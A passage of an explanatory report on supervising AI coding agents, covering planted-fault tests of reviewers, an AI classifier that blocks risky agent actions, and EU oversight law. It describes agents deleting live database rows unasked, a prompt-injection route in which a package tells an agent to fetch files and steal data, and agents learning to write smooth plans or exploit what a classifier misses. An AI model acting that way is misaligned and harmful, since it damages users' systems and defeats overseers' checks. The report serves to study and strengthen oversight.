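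A reviewer who sees two planted faults a day will have seen 96 in about ten working weeks, while a programmer who sees one a week needs nearly two years. Eight programmers who each see one a week reach 96 in 12 weeks, but their combined results give only the team's average catch rate. An average of 50% might mean that everyone catches half of the faults, or that four people catch 90% and four catch 10%.

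Managers therefore need many results before they can judge an individual. With a pass mark of seven out of ten, about one in eight reviewers with a true catch rate of 80% would fail, and nearly two in five with a true rate of 60% would pass. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the differences in scores that reflects real differences between people. About 100 fakes per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, enough for a first indication or for comparing groups. For decisions about individuals, they recommend at least 0.8 and ideally above 0.9. In the last six months of their data, reaching 0.9 would have taken 728 fakes per screener, more than any screener saw.

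### Same catch rate, different problem

The catch rate alone doesn't show what a reviewer needs. The two reviewers below both catch 70% of planted faults. Their sensitivity (d′) and criterion (c) come from the formulas in the first section.

| | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reviewer A | 70% | 1% | 2.9 | 0.9 |
| Reviewer B | 70% | 30% | 1.0 | 0 |

Reviewer A can tell faulty work from sound work but objects only when the evidence is strong. Reviewer B is much worse at telling them apart and makes up for it by objecting often. If a manager persuades both to lower their criterion by 0.5, each will catch about 85% of faults, but Reviewer A will object to only 3% of sound work and Reviewer B to 49%. Reviewer A therefore needs permission to object more readily, or to hear fewer complaints about delays. Reviewer B needs training, more time or clearer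 information about each item.

The airport system can't make this distinction because it recorded only how many bags without fakes screeners rejected, and many of those broke other rules, such as the limit on liquids. A separate test can measure how often screeners reject clean bags. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* describes one in which 124 screeners judged 128 images. Half were clean, and none of the prohibited items in the rest came from the airport's training system. However, seeing threats in half the images may make screeners readier to reject bags than they are at work.

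### Side effects and gaming

Planting faults can change how reviewers behave. If one action in 1,000 is harmful and a team plants 20 more, harmful-looking actions become 21 times as common, which should weaken the prevalence effect and make reviewers more alert. While the planting continues, this helps them catch real faults, at least those that resemble the planted ones. But the test will probably overstate how well the same reviewers catch faults after the planting stops, or how well a team without planted faults catches them.

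The fakes can also lead supervisors to mistake a real threat for a test. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners may assume a bag is safe once the system tells them it contains no fake. A programmer may approve a strange command because it is "probably the test". Supervisors should therefore treat every suspicious item as real until someone tells them otherwise. Occasional tests by another method help keep them from relying on the system's answer.

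A more basic weakness is that a team can plant only the faults it has thought of, and Becker's results suggest that practice on those won't help reviewers much with faults nobody has imagined. Outsiders can suggest different faults, and the team can add each real fault that surfaces later. It can also check whether reviewers missed those real faults more often than the planted ones, which would mean the planted faults are too easy.

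Managers can also use planted faults to score every employee, and some airports reward or penalise screeners based on their scores. Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring supervisors is a form of workplace surveillance, and that a measure tends to lose its value once it becomes a target. A reviewer whose bonus depends on the score has reason to learn the style of the planted faults, to swap tips with colleagues, or to object to everything if false alarms don't lower the score.

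It is safer to use early results to assess the team as a whole. A single miss may be bad luck, so it is also safer to respond with something harmless. Mitchell and colleagues suggest a break, a change of task or retraining. Employers should not base pay or dismissal on planted faults until they have enough results to judge a person fairly, and they should tell employees beforehand how they will use the data.

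### Cheaper warning signs

Planting faults takes work, so an organisation may prefer to look for signs of poor supervision in its existing logs. Mitchell and colleagues propose several, but each can also have an innocent explanation.

Review time should usually grow with the complexity of the work. A programmer who spends 40 seconds reviewing a 20-line change and 40 seconds reviewing a 400-line change may be skimming, but the longer change may also be routine code that a tool generated. Longer times don't prove care either, because a person can leave a window open while doing something else.

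A supervisor who starts to disagree with the agent less often may have become complacent or learned which tasks to give it, or the agent may have improved. Planted faults can help to distinguish these explanations. If the supervisor still catches as many planted faults as before, the agent has probably improved.

A supervisor who asks fewer questions when the stakes are high may have stopped thinking critically, but they may also know the system well, have better information on the screen, or be asking colleagues questions that are not logged.

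These signs are most useful for deciding where to plant faults first. If three reviewers out of 20 spend the same amount of time on every change, the team can begin with them, but it should also test a few of the others. Otherwise it can't tell whether reviewers who show the sign are weaker than the rest.

### Finding the cause of a low catch rate

A team that plants enough faults can see when supervisors miss more of them. *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from the Swiss security research centre CASRA, cites a study in which airport screeners with a high workload became worse at detecting fake threats after ten minutes. Such a pattern suggests a cause, but confirming it usually takes a second step.

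| Pattern in the catch rate | Likely cause | Another explanation | Check that would tell them apart |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Falls with time on watch | Vigilance decrement | Harder work arrives later in the shift | Give breaks at random times and see whether the rate recovers |
| Falls after a run of successes | Complacency | The successes came from easy work, and harder work followed | Plant equally hard faults after short and long runs, in similar work |
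| Falls when a partner is present | Social loafing | Pairs get the harder cases | Assign the same cases to pairs and individuals at random, then promise some pairs individual feedback |
| Falls when approval is rewarded | Conflict of interest | The reward comes with a deadline, so people have less time | Keep the deadline but remove the reward for a randomly chosen group |
| Low from the first minute | The supervisor lacks knowledge or information | The supervisor arrives tired or isn't trying | Say that a fault is present, allow unlimited time, and see whether the supervisor finds it |

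The faults must be equally difficult in every condition. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes a study that ensured this by giving all its human reviewers the same agent-written paper with 36 inserted errors. To compare one person's performance across conditions, the team needs two sets of similar faults, because the first set will no longer be new to that person.

Several causes can also contribute to a missed fault at once. A programmer may be near the end of a long shift, short of a weekly target and sure that a colleague will check the code next. A team that introduces breaks, drops the target and names one responsible reviewer in the same week may raise the catch rate, but it won't know which changes helped.

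## Dividing the work between people and automatic checks

If supervisors miss too many planted faults, their team can improve the supervisors' working conditions, hand the checking to another program, or split it between people and programs. For example, a company whose engineers approve hundreds of an agent's commands a day could send them fewer and clearer requests, or let a program block dangerous commands without asking anyone. It could also have the program handle routine commands and leave changes to the live database to the engineers.

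### The case for an automatic check

The best evidence for handing this work to automatic checks comes from Anthropic. For most subscribers, its coding agent now by default sends each action to a classifier, a second AI model that allows or blocks it. The classifier is meant to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's workspace. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually finds a safer route or asks the user. In October 2026, the company announced that it would extend this default to most of its apps.

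Anthropic gave the classifier the same 1,053 dangerous commands that it had shown to its professional testers. The testers refused 143 of them, and the classifier blocked 937, or 89%. The classifier's block rate stayed the same however long a session lasted, while the testers' refusal rate fell.

A classifier is also easier to correct than an engineer's habits. Over two weeks, Apollo Research inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work, and Anthropic used the successful ones to strengthen the classifier. The miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%, and the classifier also improved on attacks Anthropic had never seen. A company can give a correction to every user at once, whereas it has to train engineers one by one. But every copy has the same remaining weaknesses, so an attacker who finds one can use it against every user.

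Anthropic's announcement does not give the rate at which the classifier blocks safe commands. A program that blocked everything would have caught all 1,053, so the 89% alone does not show how well the classifier distinguishes dangerous commands from safe ones. At one customer, Gusto, about 10% of sessions included a block, but nobody has reported how many of those blocks were justified.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review. A model graded how severe any harm was and whether the user had explicitly asked for the harmful action. Serious unrequested harm, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier.

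Users were not randomly assigned to the two modes, so something other than the classifier may explain this difference. Those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. Those who used the classifier may have let the agent run for longer, giving it more chances to do harm. The percentages also cover only the sessions that the safety system flagged. If it flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of classifier sessions, serious unrequested harm would occur in 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all classifier sessions, so the classifier sessions would have the higher rate.

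Some of the harm in "manual" sessions may also have come from commands that nobody saw, because many users had written rules that let almost any command run without a prompt. The new mode suspends the broadest of these rules. That may account for part of its advantage, and a company could do the same without a classifier.

A separate test covered prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads. The firm Trajectory Labs tried 72 attacks ten times each on three Claude models with the classifier running, and none succeeded. But only 0.09% of attacks succeeded when Claude models ran with no permission checks, which would be about two in 2,160 attempts. The models' own resistance therefore explains most of the result. Willison describes an attack that might defeat any version of the classifier, in which a software package tells the agent to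 fetch some files before running its tests, using a command that looks routine but steals data. As protection, Willison prefers to run agents where they cannot reach anything valuable.

### How much people add to the classifier

If people and the classifier catch different commands, together they will catch more than either would alone. Anthropic's figures are detailed enough to calculate the overlap.

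| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Together they caught 943 commands. Adding people to the classifier therefore raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Testers refused 13.6% of all the commands. If their misses had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have refused about 16 of the 116 commands it allowed, but they refused only six. If every command was different, a gap this large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. Most likely, some commands looked harmless enough that both missed them. But even if testers had refused 16, the combined catch rate would have been only 90.5%, so their low catch rate matters more than the overlap. Anthropic does not say how many different commands it used. If there were only a few, the overlap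 may depend heavily on one or two.

Each extra catch would also take people about 390 hours. This assumes that one command in 1,000 is dangerous, as in the first section's example, and that each request takes eight seconds, as in Yan's experiment. People would then have to answer about 175,000 requests to stop one dangerous command that the classifier would have let through. They might do even worse in practice, because the testers did not have a classifier to rely on. The students who inspected circuit boards after a robot had checked them found fewer of the defects it had missed than students working alone did.

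These figures are strong evidence against having people approve every command as a backup to the classifier. They are weak evidence about slower review by an expert, because the testers answered prompts in the middle of other work, on code that was not theirs. A database engineer with 15 minutes and a list of the affected tables may know something that neither the testers nor the classifier could, such as that the "old" table still holds this month's invoices. If such experts caught half of the classifier's 116 misses, the combined catch rate would be 94.5%, but nobody has measured how many they would catch on these commands.

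An expert can't spend 15 minutes on every command the classifier allows. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous and the classifier blocks 89% of the dangerous ones, only about one in 9,000 of the commands it allows is dangerous. The expert therefore has to choose which commands to review by how much damage they could do. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that customers rely on.

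### The case for supporting supervisors

Mitchell and colleagues argue that developers should treat the mental demands on supervisors as seriously as the agent's abilities. Developers mostly measure whether an agent finishes tasks quickly and accurately, and leave users to notice its mistakes. But long use of the agent weakens the attention, judgement and skill that users need to notice them. They call on the companies that build agents to improve interfaces and add well-placed pauses. They also call on the organisations that use agents to provide training and breaks, and to assign supervision to people who do not gain from approval.

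The need in this argument to assess an agent's actions as it works supports automatic checks just as well, since a classifier can do that too. Mitchell and colleagues themselves propose that programs check whatever needs no judgement. Their claim that supervising weakens the ability to supervise also goes further than the evidence, since studies of skill loss among experienced doctors have had conflicting results.

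The training problem they warn about is harder to fix with a better classifier. Developers often use people's approvals to train AI systems. If tired supervisors approve whatever reads smoothly, the system may learn to write smooth plans instead of sound ones, which would make supervisors even less careful.

Suppose that 30 of every 100 plans an agent writes contain a fault, however it presents them. Supervisors who read detailed plans reject 20 of the 30 faulty ones, while those who read short, confident summaries reject only five. If both groups approve all the sound plans, the detailed plans get 80% approval and the summaries 95%. Training on approvals would favour the summaries, even though the underlying plans are just as faulty. This can happen without any developer intending it, whenever approval counts as success and supervisors approve plans they have not examined.

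Mitchell and colleagues call this loop "potential" and don't show that it has happened with agents. It is plausible, though, given the flattering GPT-4o update, which OpenAI had trained partly on users' ratings. Replacing people's approvals with a classifier's verdicts would not remove the risk, because an agent could also learn what the classifier overlooks. Mitchell and colleagues recommend checking approvals against an independent measure of how well people are supervising. A developer could get such a measure by planting faults, and then exclude approvals from sessions in which the supervisor missed them.

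The paper proposes two new remedies but tests neither. One tracks whether supervisors ask for more information when the stakes rise. The other tracks whether an agent's writing becomes more confident or easier to skim as its supervisor shows signs of fatigue. Most of the other remedies come from research on other kinds of work, and the evidence for them varies. Breaks have good support, for example, while recording one's own answer first has had mixed results. The paper reports no trial of the full set of remedies with people who supervise agents, and ends by calling for one.

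Companies may also hesitate to adopt the remedies, because early evidence suggests that users dislike systems designed to keep them from relying too much on AI. Some critics expect people to adapt without such help, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions, and the person must authorise each step while keeping track of the whole plan.

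### What supervisors need to see

Passi and Singh list four things that supervisors need: knowledge of the system, a clear view of what it is doing, control over it, and the chance to intervene in time. In the agents they studied, builders put most effort into ways to intervene, such as pause buttons and approval prompts, and less into giving supervisors knowledge and a clear view. Adding a prompt is easier than designing a usable account of what the agent has done, but supervisors need such an account to tell when to pause the agent.

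Their fieldwork in the biology laboratory includes an error that is almost impossible to see. The agent had to label each moment of a walking fly's leg movement as "stance", with the leg on the ground, or "swing", with the leg in the air. The lead researcher first checked a simple graph of the left and right legs, which should alternate. If they did not, something had already gone wrong. The graph is a useful display because it replaces a long log with one picture that an expert can judge at a glance.

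The graph does not reveal every fault, though. The laboratory used one programming language that counts video frames from zero and another that counts from one. If the agent moves data between them without adjusting the frame numbers, every label shifts by one frame, but the code runs without errors and the graph still looks right.

A program could catch this fault every time, for example by running the analysis on a test video in which the leg lifts at a known frame. But someone who understands both the experiment and the software has to devise that test. Experts may therefore use their time better by writing a check that runs on every analysis than by looking over each analysis by eye.

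Supervisors can also prevent faults by giving better instructions, but the researchers disagreed about how much to specify. With short instructions, the agent had to choose the method itself and did slightly worse. Long instructions that spelled out the method took more of the scientists' time and, in one small trial, made the agent more expensive to run. One researcher worried that long instructions would "smuggle a solution" into a test of the agent. The study covers one laboratory, so it shows how such problems arise but not how common they are.

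### Human oversight as a cover for bad systems

Even a well-supported supervisor can do harm if their presence persuades others to accept a system they should have rejected. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Some restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, some require that officials keep their discretion, and some call for "meaningful" human involvement. Green found that none of the policies in the last group defined "meaningful", and that most research suggests people cannot reliably do what the policies expect of them.

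Green thinks this creates a false sense of security. An agency can defend a flawed algorithm by saying that an official has the final word, even if the official rarely improves the result. Austria's employment service, for example, praised its algorithm for objectivity and precision, but answered critics by calling it just a "second opinion".

Green finds a similar contradiction in a 2016 ruling by the Wisconsin Supreme Court. The court allowed judges to consider a computer-generated risk score when sentencing, provided they used their own discretion. It upheld the sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But there is no reason to use a score that may never change a sentence, and if the score may change some sentences, the court needs to ask whether it is good enough to improve them.

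Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes how a supervisor who had little control over such a system can take the blame when it fails. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology at the expense of the nearest human operator, according to a summary by EPIC, an organisation that promotes ethnography.

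Some blame of this kind is justified. The operator of the Uber test car broke a rule by looking at a phone, although the company had designed a job in which someone was likely to do so. A fair judgement depends on whether the person had the time, information and authority to prevent the harm.

Green would move the main safeguard from the individual to the institution. An agency would have to justify its use of the algorithm in writing and provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works. It could use the algorithm only after public review and approval. This takes time, and an agency could still make weak evidence look strong, but it puts responsibility on the people who choose the system. Green wrote about government algorithms, but the same objection applies to automatic checks, because a classifier's approval can be as empty a defence as a person's.

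### Reasons for human authority besides accuracy

The evidence on accuracy doesn't settle who should make the final decision. A classifier needs a threshold, just as a human reviewer needs a criterion, and someone has to choose it. A company and its customers may disagree about where to set the threshold, because they may weigh missed harm and needless interruptions differently. A more accurate classifier would make the trade-off less severe, but they would still have to choose.

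Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, treat this choice of goals as part of "meaningful human control", an idea from debates about autonomous weapons. People should set a system's aims, keep the power to reject its output when the stakes are high, and remain responsible for the results. Liu and Xu acknowledge that the term has no generally accepted definition. Still, there is a reason to keep people responsible, since a court can question an official about a decision and hold them liable for it, but can't do the same to a classifier. This reason applies only if the official has real control. Otherwise they may be blamed for failures they couldn't prevent, which is the problem Elish describes as a crumple zone.

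When a decision is about an individual, there are further reasons to have a person make it. Green notes that officials with discretion can respond to unforeseen circumstances, and that many people find it dehumanising to have an algorithm judge them. Automated decisions can also make it harder for people to learn why they lost a benefit or to challenge the decision. These reasons are weighty for a prison sentence but have almost no bearing on whether an agent may delete temporary files.

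People can keep authority over an automated system without deciding every case. This matters when the system is more accurate than they are, because a patient suffers if a doctor overrules a machine's correct diagnosis. A hospital can decide which diagnoses a program may make alone, what error rate would lead to its withdrawal, and who will hear patients' complaints. Its staff then control how the program is used, even if it diagnoses better than they do, provided they can switch it off and know how well it is working.

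### Sharing the work

The strongest case for a combination is that the various parts of supervision need different abilities. The table shows one possible division.

| Question | Automatic part | Human part |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does this command break a fixed limit? | A simple rule blocks it | Write the limits and decide on exceptions |
| Is this routine, reversible command safe? | A classifier decides | Test the classifier regularly |
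| Should the agent change the live database? | A classifier checks first | An engineer who knows the database reviews the change and can refuse it |
| Should this person lose a benefit? | A program gathers the records | An official decides, gives reasons and hears objections |
| How much sound work may the classifier interrupt? | Records of blocks and errors | Managers decide, after hearing from those affected |

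The handover between program and person needs as much thought as the division of work itself. If the classifier blocks an agent three times in a row, or 20 times in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. The user then takes over when something may be wrong, perhaps after an hour of not following the work, much as Bainbridge described. But such a request is far more likely to matter than the usual prompt. A good message would list the blocked actions and the agent's goal. If the agent can safely pause, the user can read this before answering.

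The classifier is also hard to test by random sampling. If one in 9,000 of the commands it allows is dangerous, a sample of 500 of them will include a dangerous one only about 5% of the time. The team therefore needs to plant dangerous commands to test the classifier, as it does to test people. It should also repeat the test whenever the agent changes, because a new version may make mistakes that the classifier has not encountered.

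### What European law requires

Organisations in the European Union will not always be free to remove people from oversight. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include many used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. A coding agent that maintains a shop's website would probably fall outside these categories. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers, the companies that develop high-risk systems, must make effective oversight possible, so that supervisors can understand a system's limits, override its output and stop it safely.

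The article also names automation bias. Providers must enable supervisors to stay aware that people may trust the system's output automatically or too much. This requirement is modest because it covers awareness of the bias, not how often people follow wrong advice. In Skitka's experiment, teaching students about such errors only partly prevented them.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, warn that providers may treat their duty on automation bias as merely a duty to give notice. They argue that notice would not be enough, because the article also requires oversight to be effective. They also point out that this explicit duty falls on the provider, but the organisation using the system controls workload, training and other conditions that affect the bias. That organisation must assign competent, trained supervisors with the necessary authority and support, but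 the rule requiring this does not mention automation bias.

Enforcement will be difficult. A single wrong approval rarely proves bias, since careful people also make mistakes, and some decisions have no agreed right answer to compare it with. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that testing each oversight arrangement for the bias would be ideal, but they doubt that lawmakers will require anything so expensive. They also ask why the law names over-reliance but not the opposite error of rejecting good advice. One possible reason is that lawmakers value human autonomy enough to accept some human error.

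For certain systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, the article also requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. The law allows exceptions in areas such as policing and border control. Separate verification matters because a second person who knows that a colleague has already confirmed the match may check it less carefully.

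These requirements do not apply yet. They were due to take effect for many high-risk systems on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force on 27 July postponed them, according to the National Law Review. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products such as medical devices and machinery.
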